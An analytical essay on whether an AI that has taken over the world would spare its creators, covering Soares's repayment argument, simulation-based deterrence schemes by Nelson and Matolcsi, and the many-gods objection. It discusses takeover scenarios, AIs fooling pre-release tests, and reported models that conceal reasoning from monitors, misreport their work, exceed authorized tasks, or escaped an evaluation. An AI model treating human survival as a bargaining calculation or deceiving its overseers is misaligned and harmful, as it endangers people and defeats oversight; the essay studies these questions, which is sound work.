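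A commenter pointed out that checking code may be easier than writing it, and in this scheme the AI does the writing. Another objection is that all the AIs the humans might create could resolve in advance to refuse such a low offer, so the humans would get only refusals however many they tried. That may well force the humans to offer more, but it doesn't help those who can't verify anything, and Soares's main claim is about them.

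Competition could ruin the bargain even if the humans could read minds perfectly. One commenter imagines that another laboratory will soon release an AI that wants staples. The paperclip AI can refuse the humans' demand for half the universe and stay in its box, and in return the staple AI will later make three quarters of the universe into paperclips and keep the rest for staples. Both AIs do better than they would if the humans got their half. If the humans reduce their demand to a fifth, the staple AI can settle for less than a fifth. The commenter thinks the humans might still get a few galaxies, because the second AI starts months later and can't reach quite as much.

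### The price of one star

A star system is about a trillionth of a trillionth (10⁻²⁴) of the resources an AI could reach. By the repayment formula, the AI should be willing to give one up if its creators were more likely to release a repayer than a traitor by just one part in 10²⁴. If they would release a traitor with a probability of one half, the probability that they would release a repayer need only be 5 × 10⁻²⁵ higher. It's hard to believe that any human inspection would fail to make that much difference.

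Soares thinks it would fall short, because the AI will judge these probabilities after it has had the time and means to investigate. With a star at stake, the AI could use resources on the scale of a star to study how humans work. It could scan the brains of the people who approved its release to learn what they looked at and how they decided, and it would find out if they had looked in the wrong place. Driving the chance of dependence below 10⁻²⁴ takes about as much evidence as 80 independent coin tosses, since 2⁸⁰ is roughly 10²⁴. (Soares says about 75.) He accepts that a human has a better chance than 10⁻²⁴ of reading an AI correctly, but argues that either success or failure, such as never noticing the password, would leave evidence for the AI to find.

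An updateless AI can still act on what it learns in this way, because its policy can include the investigation. It can adopt the rule "repay if my creators' decision turns out to have depended on it, and otherwise don't". It loses nothing by not repaying creators whose decision didn't depend on it, because they would have released it anyway. The AI would do worse under this rule only if other creators could tell it apart from a rule of always repaying and insisted on the latter, and they would have to read the AI very well to do that.

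Eighty coin tosses' worth of evidence is not a lot to have about an ordinary fact, such as which files a programmer opened, but it's harder to see how the AI could be that sure of what she would have done if the same program had given a different output. FDT still has no settled method for such cases, and an AI unsure which method was right would have trouble being sure of anything to 24 decimal places. Soares offers his view as a guess.

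Leftover doubt of this kind can also count against the humans. If the AI can't rule out some obscure way in which its future kindness helped to get it released, it also can't rule out one in which that kindness made its release less likely. A commenter who thinks that some AIs will see faint correlations everywhere compares the resulting influence to shuffling an already random deck. Still, creators who inspect an AI are trying to reject hostile ones, which tilts the doubt slightly towards repayment. Soares doesn't show that a superintelligence would find this tilt smaller than 10⁻²⁴.

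Soares's number may overstate the humans' chances, however, because sparing them would take more than matter. According to Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, the AI would probably lose more through delay. Keeping people alive might slow its industrial expansion by less than a month, which would probably lose it well under a billionth of its long-run resources. A billionth is 10¹⁵ times the share in Soares's example. If the AI stood to lose that much, it could dismiss its creators' claim on about 30 coin tosses' worth of evidence, which makes his conclusion much easier to believe.

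Ryan Greenblatt, who set out this estimate, had earlier replied to Soares. He agreed that decision theory won't get humans a large share of the universe, but thought Soares had failed to rule out a tiny one, between a millionth and a trillionth. He also complained that Soares had switched partway through to arguing about whether humans would get half the universe. But Greenblatt's case for a tiny share doesn't rest on the dependence condition. Redwood Research lists two reasons an AI might spare humans. It may care about them slightly, or others with power may compensate it for keeping them alive. Redwood puts the chance of at least a small motivation at about 85%, but still expects around half of all people to die in a takeover, many of them in the struggle. One reader replied that he would put the chance of even a small motivation, including compensation from others, at no more than 10–15%.

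Soares says he isn't confident that humanity would get nothing. Aliens might pay the AI for stored copies of human minds, for instance, but he would call that charity from the aliens, not a trade between humans and their AI. So he and Greenblatt disagree about how likely people are to survive, but hardly at all about whether an AI would owe its creators anything if they would have released it regardless of how it would behave.

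### What developers test for

Soares's woman with the box is only guessing, whereas AI companies test models before release and sometimes act on the results. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra. Rai (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that internal tests had found the model more deceptive than its predecessor. It sometimes misreported what it had done, and it tended to go beyond authorized tasks without checking back. The model had also become better at completing complex tasks, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, so an equally capable model that stayed within its instructions would probably have been released. The dependence condition therefore seems to hold for this kind of conduct.

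The condition may still fail for conduct after a takeover. To an FDT agent, "a user wants this program fixed" is a different input from "I now control the world". Two AIs could respond the same way to the first and in opposite ways to the second. Tests that present only the first can't distinguish them, and a stricter pass mark doesn't help, because it lowers *p* and *q* equally and leaves their ratio at 1.

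Testers could do better if they staged a takeover that the AI believed was real, or read its long-term plans from its internal workings, as interpretability researchers hope to do. They might also do better if an AI couldn't behave differently in power than in tests, perhaps because training had made respect for limits a single habit. Even a very small success would be enough. Suppose developers would release 90% of the AIs that would spare humans and 89% of those that wouldn't. If the whole difference came from testers detecting what each AI would do in power, the ceiling would be 1 − 89/90, or about 1.1% of everything the AI has. That is more than ten million times the billionth that Redwood Research gives as an upper estimate of what the AI would give up by sparing humans. Even if nearly all of the difference came from training that happened to produce both good test results and later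 restraint, the remainder could still be enough to justify sparing the Earth.

Whether anything would remain depends on how well AIs can pretend to be transparent, and recent accounts from inside the companies are discouraging. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic, OpenAI grapple with unreleased AI models, Axios reports* relays claims from more than two dozen sources that the most advanced internal models increasingly conceal their reasoning and give deceptive explanations meant to satisfy human monitors. The claims are second-hand, and they don't show that a model was hiding plans for a world without human control. But they fit Soares's prediction that an AI facing inspection will have reason to show inspectors whatever they want to see.

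Being withheld is also a weaker threat to a model than never being built. OpenAI plans to keep refining the model underlying GPT-6.1 Astra, and Digital Trends expects the work to help shape later versions of GPT-6. If an AI's goals survived this refinement, failing a test would only delay it, so a world in which it failed would be worth almost as much to it as one in which it passed. But it would lose a great deal if retraining replaced its goals.

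An AI might not need anyone to release it. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a cybersecurity evaluation and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. If an AI took over from inside a laboratory, the decision that mattered would be the decision to train it, which its creators made before there was a finished AI to examine.

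In November 2026 Anthropic postponed a decision of that earlier kind. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reported that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models and moved the start of its next model's training from November to January. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that no particular incident had prompted the delay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, and he called for mandatory testing by government agencies or licensed outsiders. A general delay holds back repayers and traitors alike, so by itself it gives neither a reason to repay. It could give them one if the company used the time to develop tests of what a model would do with power, and based its decision about whether to go ahead on the results.

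If an AI investigated all this and found no dependence, it would have learned only why its apparent creators built it. *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* accepts that Soares refutes the weaker hopes of a bargain, but proposes that the payment could come from someone else, who may be simulating both the AI and the people who seem to have made it.

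## Can the chance of being simulated give an AI a reason to spare its creators?

In 2007 Rolf Nelson publicly promised that if people built a friendly AI instead of a rogue AI that took over, the friendly AI would run a copy of that rogue AI in a simulated world. It would switch the copy off if it destroyed the humans there. A real rogue AI that had heard of the promise couldn't tell whether it was the original or the copy. *Message to Any Future AI* (Turchin, 2021) quotes Nelson's aim of deterring a rogue AI "by casting doubt into its mind", which Nelson gave a low but non-zero chance of working.

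If an AI thinks it might be simulated, its reason to spare its creators can depend only on what the people running its world, if there are any, will do after it acts. It doesn't have to owe its creators anything. It can accept that they released it on a guess, and that their choice didn't depend on how it would treat them.

Nelson later found the same idea in a 2004 paper by the philosopher Adam Elga, and discussed it in *Adam Elga on deterrence* (2007). In Elga's paper, Dr. Evil learns that someone has made a duplicate of him, whose situation feels exactly like his own, and will torture the duplicate unless it surrenders. Elga was uncomfortable with his own conclusion that a rational Dr. Evil should surrender. Nelson suspected that Elga himself would not surrender. He granted that people would dismiss such an argument, but thought a rogue AI might accept it under some circumstances.

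He worked out one such case as a puzzle. Alice and Bob each offer to build a friendly AI, and a coin toss decides who does it. Alice would succeed, but Bob would accidentally build an AI that cares only about its own reward signal. Seizing the world with no regard for anyone is worth 1 to Bob's AI, and seizing it while leaving people their freedom is worth 0.999. Before the toss, Alice announces that if she wins, her friendly AI will build a copy of Bob's AI, feed it the observations it would have had if Bob had won, and cut off its reward unless it leaves people free.

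Let *P* be the probability that Bob's AI assigns to being Alice's copy. If it ignores people, it gets 1 if it is the original and nothing if it is the copy, so ignoring them is worth 1 − *P*. Leaving them free is worth 0.999 either way, so it should leave them free whenever *P* is above 0.001. In the puzzle, the AI halves a hypothesis's probability for every extra bit needed to describe it, so *P* can be above 0.001 even if "I am the copy" takes nearly ten bits more to describe than "I am the original" (2¹⁰ is about 1,000).

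The puzzle also requires that Bob's AI can predict what Alice's AI will do. Nelson's design assigns zero value to any future it can't compute, so if Alice's AI were too complicated to predict, Bob's AI would give no value to the world in which it was the copy.

### From one man's pledge to a general suspicion

Nelson didn't want to depend on having worded his promise well, so he proposed a second one. After a good outcome, people would ask their AI which promise they could have made beforehand would have worked best, and then keep that promise as though they had made it. He limited this to promises that would use no more than about a hundred-thousandth of their resources. Turchin points out that a rogue AI might not believe that Nelson would ever have a friendly AI to ask, or that such an AI could model the rogue one.

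Nelson listed other ways to fail in *Things that could go wrong*. The AI might destroy the world before it thought about simulations, or its makers might have built in the belief that its world is real. The most important problem for the paperclip AI is that a goal may refer only to things outside any simulation. Nelson's penalty of switching the copy off hurts an AI that wants reward, but an AI that counts only real paperclips has none to lose inside the simulation. It would do best to act as if its world were real. To influence it, the simulators would have to offer something it wants in their own world.

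Bostrom's *Superintelligence* describes a more general idea, anthropic capture, in which an AI may try to please simulators because it thinks it is probably in a simulation. No one has to have made a promise, so Turchin's doubts about Nelson don't apply. But without a promise, the AI has to work out who the simulators are and what would please them.

A later version, which a writer on the forum LessWrong reconstructed from a conversation and credited to Ryan Greenblatt, narrows down who might be running the simulation. Only a few parties, including the paperclip AI and humanity, could end up in control of the Earth. Whichever of them wins may well want to simulate the moment when the outcome was decided, because so much depended on it. The AI may eventually get convincing evidence that its training is over, but that wouldn't rule out a simulation run by humans who won.

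Humans who have just succeeded in building a friendly AI are in the same position. They may be in a simulation run by a paperclip AI that won, and it might reward people who make a few paperclips. If every possible winner reasons this way, each sets something aside for the others in proportion to their chances of winning. Humans care a great deal about people dying and much less about distant galaxy clusters, so the AI leaves them the Earth and they leave it some of those clusters. The writer was not at all confident that this works, but it suggests why winners might make these concessions for selfish reasons, whereas Nelson had to rely on people keeping their word.

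### Ten planets for one

Matolcsi turned the idea into a specific offer in 2024. He assumes that in some branches humans build a superintelligence that shares their goals and settle a large part of the universe. They use a small part of their resources to simulate societies that are about to build powerful AI. The simulations only have to fool an AI that is just clever enough to take over its world and hasn't yet built much more powerful successors. If computer simulations weren't good enough, the humans could use real planets with artificial skies and let life evolve there.

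The simulators wait until an AI takes over and then watch what it does. To earn the reward, it must

1. make sure that nobody builds another dangerous AI, without otherwise harming people;
2. rewrite its own code so that neither it nor its successors will ever harm the humans on Earth, and will leave them free for at least a billion years;
3. finish this rewriting before it becomes much more intelligent or better informed, and before it starts testing whether its world is real.

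Once the AI seems to have done all this, the simulators check that its new code will protect the humans. They reveal themselves only if the code passes, and then give the AI ten planets in their own universe. It can use them as it likes, except to torture anything that can suffer. If it harms people or starts testing too soon, they stop it, and the best it can expect is a server to run on.

Matolcsi would also reward an AI that only partly spared humanity. He would reduce the ten-planet reward in proportion to the number of people the AI killed while taking over, but would still give it two planets if it left some population alive and free for good. He would also give it two if it killed everyone physically but kept them running as uploaded minds that had real experiences. An AI that improved life on Earth in ways its inhabitants accepted could earn ten more.

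The third requirement exists because the AI's beliefs will change. As it spreads through space, it will find it harder to believe that anyone would simulate so much, and will grow more confident that its world is real. By then, the rule against harming people is already in its code. Turchin argues that an AI should put off killing humans because it can always kill them later but can't undo killing them. That is a good reason to wait, but an AI that only waited would kill them once it no longer doubted that its world was real.

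### When sparing pays

Let *q* be the probability that the AI is in base reality, and let *s* be the share of simulations whose simulators reward sparing. *R* is the reward and *c* is the cost of sparing, both measured in real planets. If the AI is in base reality, sparing loses it *c*. If it is in a simulation that rewards sparing, which has probability (1 − *q*)*s*, it gains *R*. Suppose that in all other simulations it makes no difference. The AI should then spare the humans when

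(1 − *q*)*sR* > *qc*.

In Matolcsi's example, the AI gets ten planets for giving up one, so *R* = 10 and *c* = 1. Suppose a fifth of simulators reward sparing. If the AI thinks its world is equally likely to be real or simulated, its expected gain from sparing its creators is 0.5 × 0.2 × 10 = 1 planet and its expected loss is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, so it spares them. If it is 95% sure that its world is real, the expected gain is 0.05 × 0.2 × 10 = 0.1 and the expected loss is 0.95, so it takes the Earth apart.

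The offer could still work in the second case if the reward were larger. *R* has to exceed *c* × *q*/((1 − *q*)*s*), which is 95 planets in this case and about 5,000 for an AI that is 99.9% sure. Both are small amounts to anyone who owns billions of planets. Matolcsi says the number ten is made up and that the winners should set the reward high enough to work, but they might not give it at all.

The AI may also give up more than one planet by sparing people. If keeping them alive delays its expansion, some galaxies move permanently out of reach and neighbouring aliens may claim others. Matolcsi estimates that a year's delay would lose at most one part in 100 million of what the AI could otherwise reach. With that loss and the same *s*, the reward would have to be more than five parts in 100 million of a reachable universe for the AI that thinks it equally likely to be simulated or not, and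 nearly one part in a million for the AI that is 95% sure it is not simulated.

The condition also explains why the simulators can't allow the AI to investigate first. At even odds, committing immediately is worth 1.0 − 0.5 = 0.5 planets to the AI. If it could find out where it was and spare people only in a simulation, it would keep the whole 1.0 and lose nothing in base reality. An AI would prefer that, and humans in base reality would die. So the simulators give nothing to an AI that investigates before it commits. Whether they could stop it from finding out is a separate question.

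A CDT agent can accept the offer, even though it refuses to repay its creators, because its act would cause the reward. It doesn't know whether it is in a simulation, but CDT allows for uncertainty about facts that are already settled. The AI would observe "I exist and I have taken over" whether or not it is in a simulation, so it doesn't have to follow a policy that it now knows won't benefit it, whereas an updateless agent does when it repays its creators.

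In base reality, though, the AI gets no reward for sparing humans. It gives up a planet and lets them survive because it can't tell whether it is in a simulation, where it would be rewarded.

### Copies and stakes

Some people object that an agent should weigh how much it controls in each world, not just count its copies. If the paperclip AI is in base reality, its choices decide what happens to a universe, but if it is in a simulation, it controls only a program that somebody can switch off. So it should act as though its world were real, even if there are a million simulated copies for each original.

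This would be decisive if the simulators wanted half the universe, because the AI could then lose half of everything in base reality and they would have to offer a comparable prize. But they want one planet, and an AI with linear value loses the same amount by giving up one planet however large its empire is. Its decision depends on how much difference the choice makes in each world, which *R* and *c* already measure.

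The objection does show that counting copies can mislead. Suppose that humans win in 10% of branches and the AI wins in 90%, and that the winning humans set aside 1,000 planets for rewards. They might run one simulation and offer all 1,000 planets to the AI in it. If all simulations reward sparing, *q* is then 0.9, and the AI compares an expected gain of 0.1 × 1,000 = 100 with an expected loss of 0.9. Or they might run 100 simulations and offer ten planets in each. Simulated AIs then greatly outnumber real ones, so *q* falls to about 0.083, and the AI compares a gain of 9.17 with a loss of 0.083. The AI is much surer that it is in a simulation, but the expected gain is still about 111 times the expected loss. For an AI with linear value, only the total reward matters, however many simulations it is divided among.

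Simulations in which nobody cares whether the AI spares anyone also leave the comparison unchanged, because they lower *q* and *s* together. Nelson worried that a rogue AI might create a large number of simulated copies of itself, and a commenter on Matolcsi's proposal suggested that a victorious AI could do this to reassure its younger self. But that would help only if it rewarded the copies for *not* sparing people, and it would have to offer more than the humans did. Matolcsi thinks this would be difficult, because some humans would give up far more than one planet to save the Earth, while an AI with linear value wouldn't give up that much for it.

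The answer changes if each additional planet is worth less to the AI than the last. Suppose an AI values what it personally ends up owning at the square root of the number of planets, and that it could own a billion in base reality. Giving up one of them lowers that value by only about 0.000016. In a simulation, getting ten planets rather than none raises it by 3.16. At *q* = 0.95 and *s* = 0.2, where the AI with linear value refused to spare people, this AI's expected gain from sparing them is 0.05 × 0.2 × 3.16, or about 0.032, and its expected loss is 0.95 × 0.000016, or about 0.000015. The gain is roughly 2,000 times the loss. The AI would continue to spare people until it was about 99.997% sure that its world was real.

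With such an AI, running more simulations does help the humans. They have ten times as much influence on it if they divide their 1,000 planets among 100 copies, because each copy values its first ten planets so highly.

An AI that cares only about surviving is even easier to influence. Matolcsi would guarantee such an AI's survival if it handed power to a successor that shared human goals and would protect it. The AI would have a 50% chance of survival if it only left people alone, and at most a 25% chance if it harmed them needlessly. At *q* = 0.95 and *s* = 0.2, leaving people alone therefore raises its overall chance of survival by at least 0.05 × 0.2 × 0.25, or a quarter of a percentage point. That gain is small, but such an AI has no use for the extra planet, so it would refuse only if it thought that free humans on Earth would reduce its chance of survival by more than that.

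Michael Vassar, commenting on Nelson's list, suggested two reasons a reward might not persuade the AI. The AI might think that if its world was real, it had a small chance of an infinite payoff, which would outweigh any finite reward. Or it might measure success by the fraction of available resources it obtains. If the simulators' universe is a thousand times larger than the one the AI sees, ten planets there are worth only a hundredth as much to it as one planet in its own. Nelson replied that he wasn't sure what this measure meant, but a simulator who didn't know how an AI measured its success could easily offer too little.

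### Paying the AI with its own planets

Soares argued against an earlier form of this plan, in which the humans don't win anywhere. They ask the AI for half the universe and promise to use it to run many copies of the AI, so that the AI can't be sure it is the original. The copies that cooperate would share 1% of the universe. If the AI refuses, it keeps everything, which is worth 1. If it agrees, it has its own half plus the 1%, which is worth 0.51, so it refuses.

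The copies don't help because they exist only if the AI agrees. If the AI is going to refuse, nobody ever gets the resources to simulate it, so it can be certain that it is the original, and *q* is 1. In the sparing condition, *q* was the same whatever the AI did. Even if the humans gave back everything they received, the AI would only break even.

In Matolcsi's proposal, the reward comes from branches that humans already control, and they run the simulations there regardless of what the AI does in its own branch. He also asks the AI for one planet and offers it ten. Soares's arithmetic is right, but it applies only to humans who have nothing of their own to offer. Soares's doubt about whether simulators would reward kindness to humans, when they might reward almost anything else, applies to both plans.

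### An agent inside someone's prediction

The simulators discussed so far are testing the AI. A predictor might also run a simulation to find out what an agent will do. If so, an agent facing Newcomb's problem may be in the predictor's simulation, before anyone has filled the box.

*Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) examines how far this idea can go. Suppose a CDT agent thinks she is equally likely to be the real chooser or the simulated one. If she is simulated, taking only the opaque box makes the predictor put $1,000,000 in it. If she is the real chooser, taking only that box loses her $1,000. The expected gain from taking one box is 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500, so she takes one box, as EDT and FDT agents do.

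The CDT agent still reasons differently from an FDT agent, who imagines her decision settling both the prediction and the real choice. The CDT agent thinks her act influences only one of them, and she doesn't know which.

A less accurate predictor makes it harder to say what she should believe. Suppose the predictor is right 75% of the time because it tosses a coin first. On heads it fills the box at random, and on tails it simulates the agent and fills the box if she takes only that one. There is one copy of her on heads and two on tails. Halfers hold that finding herself in the problem gives her no evidence about the coin, so the chance that she is in a simulation is half of one half, or 1/4. Thirders count the expected number of copies in each position. The three positions are equally common and one is simulated, so the chance is 1/3. On either view she takes one box, expecting to gain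 about $249,000 by doing so if she is a halfer and $333,000 if she is a thirder.

In general, though, thirding is the view that makes CDT agree with the policy that was best beforehand. Piccione and Rubinstein showed this in 1997 for problems in which everyone whose choice depends on the agent's is an exact copy of her. Cooper and colleagues extend the result to predictors and similar agents whose choices depend on hers in more complicated ways. In the simplest case, the other party behaves as if it sampled the agent's choice a fixed number of times and then applied some rule to the results. Cooper and colleagues prove that the best policy is then always one that a CDT agent with thirding beliefs can follow without wanting to deviate. Samples that the other party takes but ignores make no difference, just as simulations run without regard to whether the AI spares its creators make no difference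 to the paperclip AI.

But it may not be the only policy she can follow. In the main example, Dorothea plays a prisoner's dilemma with her twin Theodora. Theodora has to choose twice, with a drug erasing her memory in between, and she counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. Her choices depend on Dorothea's as though, each time, she ran three simulations of Dorothea and, with probability 5/6, did what most of them did. That makes six simulated Dorotheas and one real one, so if Dorothea accepts thirding, she is 6/7 sure that she is in a simulation.

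She would not want to change any of three policies if she expected to follow it: always defecting, cooperating with a probability of about 0.36, or cooperating with a probability of about 0.88. The last is the best policy available, with an average payoff of about 2.19. Always defecting yields 2.08, and cooperating with a probability of 0.36 yields only 1.68, the lowest of any policy. So even with the right beliefs about where she might be, a CDT agent can settle on a bad policy because she expects to follow it. Matolcsi's AI doesn't have this problem, because the simulators run their tests whatever the AI is disposed to do.

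Cooper and colleagues can extend the method to any case in which the other party's behaviour changes smoothly with the agent's policy, but not to every case in which it jumps. For example, a predictor's behaviour jumps if it fills the box only for agents at least 90% likely to take one box. In some cases of this kind, no reasonable view about where the agent might be will make CDT consistent with the best policy.

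Creators who predict their AI by simulating it can give it a reason to spare them, even if it is a CDT agent, which would never repay them for something they had already done. Suppose they run the AI once in a staged takeover that it can't distinguish from a real one, and build it only if it spares the people there. After what looks like a takeover, an AI that expects to spare people should think it equally likely that it is in the test or in the real world. In the test, sparing people causes its creators to build it, which is worth *V* − *c* to it, where *V* is the value to it of existing and winning, and *c* is the value it gives up by sparing people in the real world. In the real world, it just gives up *c*. So it has reason to spare them as long as *c* is less than half of *V*, and giving up the Earth would lose it perhaps a billionth of *V*.

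The creators would have to run that test, or something that behaved very much like it. Cooper and colleagues suggest that an agent should perhaps identify with an accurate prediction of it even if the predictor doesn't run a simulation, because the prediction will match what the agent does. But the woman who released the AI on a 50% guess would have made the same guess about a traitor. Her reasoning didn't depend on what this AI would do after taking over, so the AI has no reason to think it might be inside her prediction.

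## What would the simulators want?

The sparing condition covered only simulators who reward an AI for sparing humans and those who don't care. But some might reward it for wiping people out, or for something it can't do while they are alive. Let *h* be the share of simulations run by simulators like these, and suppose they give the same reward *R* as those who reward sparing. As before, *s* is the share run by simulators who reward sparing, *q* is the probability that the AI's world is real, and *c* is what the AI loses there by sparing people.

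An AI that spares people can expect (1 − *q*)*sR* from simulators, minus *qc*. An AI that takes the Earth apart can expect (1 − *q*)*hR*. Sparing is therefore better when

(1 − *q*)(*s* − *h*)*R* > *qc*.

In the earlier example, the AI had a 50% chance of being in a simulation, and a fifth of simulators rewarded sparing people, giving ten planets for one. With those numbers, the AI now spares people only if *h* is below 0.1. If *h* is also a fifth, the rewards cancel out and the AI only loses by sparing people. If *h* is larger than *s*, raising *R* makes things worse for the humans. If the two groups give rewards of different sizes, we have to multiply each group's share by its own reward, so a few simulators giving large rewards can outweigh many giving small ones.

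Philosophers call this problem the many-gods objection to Pascal's wager. Blaise Pascal argued that believing in God requires little sacrifice and might win an infinite reward, so a sensible person will bet on it. The objection is that some other god might give an infinite reward to people who don't believe in Pascal's. Any chance of an infinite prize, however small, has infinite expected value, so Pascal's gambler can't settle the matter by asking which god is more likely. The AI can, because ten planets is a finite prize. It only has to show that *s* is larger than *h* by a wide enough margin, not that *h* is zero.

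### Any purpose at all

Soares doubts that the AI could show even this. In a passage quoted in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, he accepts that some copies of him are in simulations, but sees "no particular reason" to expect simulators to reward the paperclip AI for being nice to humans. They might just as well reward it for pursuing its own goal effectively, or for making corkscrews.

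It's easy to invent other purposes. Aliens might be looking for an AI to use as a weapon, or running a tournament in which only the most ruthless AIs reach the next round. Simulators might also want to be entertained, and the economist Robin Hanson has advised people to be entertaining for that reason. A massacre might be more exciting to watch than a peaceful handover.

*Alignment by default*, a 2024 post, defends the opposite view. It starts from Yudkowsky's estimate that a superintelligence surrounding the Sun with solar collectors would lose about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of its income by leaving a gap for the Earth's sunlight. The post argues that the AI would surely assign a higher probability than that to someone testing whether it would spare its creators.

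A critic in the comments offered other stories. The AI might be a subroutine of a more powerful AI that is looking for the best way to get rid of humanity and will carry out the best subroutine's plan in reality. Or a company might be choosing an AI for a video game, and the winner would run on many computers. The critic thought that the wishes of a simulation's makers can't be inferred from those of the people inside it, and that any one story is less likely than all the alternatives together.

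The post's author objected that this argument proves too much, since it would also imply that someone who learned that God had made her would learn nothing about the purpose of her life. The critic answered that she would learn something if she were certain that a particular being had made her. But an AI that comes to suspect it is in a simulation becomes less sure who made it, because it had previously thought humans did.

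That is a good reply, but the critic overstates *h* by counting too many tests as incompatible with sparing people. The critic claims that the AI should spare people only if a test of sparing is more likely than all the incompatible tests combined. But a simulator who wants corkscrews will presumably reward the AI for making them whether or not anyone on Earth is alive, and the AI can make them from other planets. Such a simulator belongs in neither *s* nor *h*. The author made a similar mistake in the humans' favour, by listing tests of whether the AI can trade with its creators or achieve its goals unnoticed. As the critic pointed out, an AI could pass the trading test by trading with people and then killing them.

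Tests of efficiency are harder to classify. Suppose a share *g* of simulators reward the AI in proportion to how much it builds. If it spares the Earth, it loses 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of that reward. Simulators who reward sparing the Earth outweigh them if *s* is greater than 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ × *g*. So even if nearly all simulators want efficiency, one in a billion who cares about the humans is enough to outweigh them. But if only the best performer gets a prize, as in the stories about the subroutine and the video game, the AI might lose everything because of a tiny handicap. Simulators who run contests like these do count towards *h*.

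If *s* − *h* is very small, other small risks can matter more. Commenters mentioned the chance that the surviving humans will fight back or build a second AI. The author replied that the AI could let people live and still stop them from building anything dangerous, and would lose almost nothing by doing so. That seems right for an AI in full control, but it may not be during the takeover, when the humans could still win.

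### Who would go to the trouble?

Matolcsi, like Greenblatt, expects the simulators to be whoever won control of a planet like this one, either people's descendants or an AI that replaced them. He thinks the descendants have at least as strong a reason as the AI to run such a simulation, which would make the simulators at least as likely to be friendly as humanity is to win. An AI might find so many other possible simulators that a successful humanity no longer stood out, he concedes, but he considers this unlikely.

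His estimate gives a value for *s* but not for *h*. Suppose humans win 10% of the time, AIs win the rest, and each winner runs equally many simulations. If human winners always rewarded sparing humans and AI winners always rewarded the opposite, *s* would be 0.1 and *h* would be 0.9, and the humans would not be spared. But an AI with linear value has little reason to bid against humans over a single planet. If AI winners therefore offer nothing, *h* is close to zero, and at even odds a reward of just over ten planets would save the humans.

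*Alignment by default* proposes a test that requires a world convincing enough to fool a superintelligence. A commenter asked why people who could build such a world would still need to find out how the superintelligence behaves. The author replied that they might first build an AI that is good at generating realistic worlds, and that watching other AIs in those worlds might be the best test they have. This is plausible, because developers today learn about their models mostly by watching how the models behave.

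Turchin offers a reason for such tests that doesn't require humans to win anywhere. An AI that builds an improved successor has the same problem its makers had, because the successor might turn on it. So the AI could put its successor in a simulated world where weak creatures seem to have created it, and see how the successor treats them. It might also give the successor an arbitrary goal, such as making paperclips, to check that its way of making decisions is safe whatever its goal. If this is common, many simulators who don't care about humans will still reward an AI that spares them.

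The weakness in this argument is that a parent AI wants its successor to be loyal to the parent. A successor that gives up planets for anyone who might have made it is wasteful from the parent's point of view. If the parent could test for loyalty to itself alone, it would probably do that instead.

Turchin also suggests that many simulations model only one or a few characters in detail. An AI that has just taken over the world is likely to be one of them, so whoever runs such a simulation is probably interested in what the AI does. But someone looking for a ruthless AI would be just as interested.

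Turchin roughly estimates a probability of 0.5 that the AI is in a simulation, 0.1 that such a simulation is testing its behaviour, and 0.1 that such a test is mainly about how it treats its creators. The combined probability is 0.005. He expects kindness to humans to use less than a millionth of the AI's resources, so the risk of failing the test by being unkind is at least 5,000 times the share of resources the AI would save.

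The calculation leaves out the simulators who want the opposite. If the AI gives them a probability of 0.004, the difference between the two probabilities is 0.001, which is still 1,000 times what the AI gives up by sparing people. If it gives them 0.006, then by the same calculation it should kill everyone. When the AI gives up so little by sparing people, its decision depends almost entirely on which of two small and very uncertain probabilities is larger.

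Turchin answers the many-gods objection with his argument for putting off actions that can't be undone. But that argument doesn't show that *s* is larger than *h*, and simulators who want ruthlessness could penalize an AI for waiting.

### A simulator that only wants data

James Miller of Smith College thinks the simulator is probably a paperclip maximizer that has already taken over its own world. In *Our Reality*, he hypothesizes that it expects to meet other superintelligences as it spreads through space and wants to know what they are likely to value. Knowing this would help it find possible trading partners and decide how much to invest in weapons. Evolved minds vary much less than possible AIs, so it simulates many evolved species and records which AIs they build.

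Miller argues that this would explain why we live just before the arrival of superintelligent AI, why we see no aliens, and why our history is full of suffering that a humane simulator wouldn't allow. It would also explain why people are racing to build something so dangerous. Nearly all careful species would build AIs that share their goals, so the simulator can learn what it needs from a few simulations of them. It needs to run many more simulations of reckless species, because they produce a wide variety of AIs.

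One commenter objected that an AI that shared its makers' goals would need the same information about its rivals, so we can't infer from the purpose what kind of AI is running the simulation. Another pointed out that engineers don't simulate aeroplanes molecule by molecule. A much cruder model, perhaps without any conscious people in it, might be enough to predict which AI humans would build. Miller lists a similar doubt among the reasons he could be wrong.

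Even if Miller is right, the AI's choice changes little. A simulator that only collects data doesn't reward any choice, so it counts toward neither *s* nor *h*. Miller also predicts that each run ends once humans lose control, partly because a simulated superintelligence could be dangerous to whoever is running it. An AI that has held power for a week could therefore conclude that it isn't in one of these simulations.

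Suffering is also weaker evidence against being in a simulation for the AI than it is for us. Matolcsi wants everyone in his simulations to end up glad to have lived, and would prefer to fill them with willing actors or figures that aren't conscious. A person who suffers knows that she is conscious, but the AI can't tell whether the people it sees are.

But the AI may know that it is itself suffering. Matolcsi admits that an AI whose life was constant misery might conclude that no decent simulator would have created it, and that it was therefore free to kill everyone. He would refuse to create such an AI even to close this gap in the argument, and can only hope that nobody creates one by accident.

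### Weighing the stories by simplicity

An AI might halve a hypothesis's probability for each extra bit needed to describe it, as Bob's AI does in Nelson's puzzle. At first, this seems to make "the simulators reward sparing" and "the simulators reward killing" about equally probable, because they differ by one word and neither is obviously simpler.

But this kind of prior applies to whole worlds, not single sentences. To explain what it sees, the AI already needs a description of physical laws under which humans evolve. Simulators who descend from those humans and care about people follow from the same laws, so the description doesn't need to specify their tastes separately. A being from outside known physics that happens to love corkscrews needs a longer description, which must add both the being and its taste. The prior therefore gives little weight to most of the arbitrary gods.

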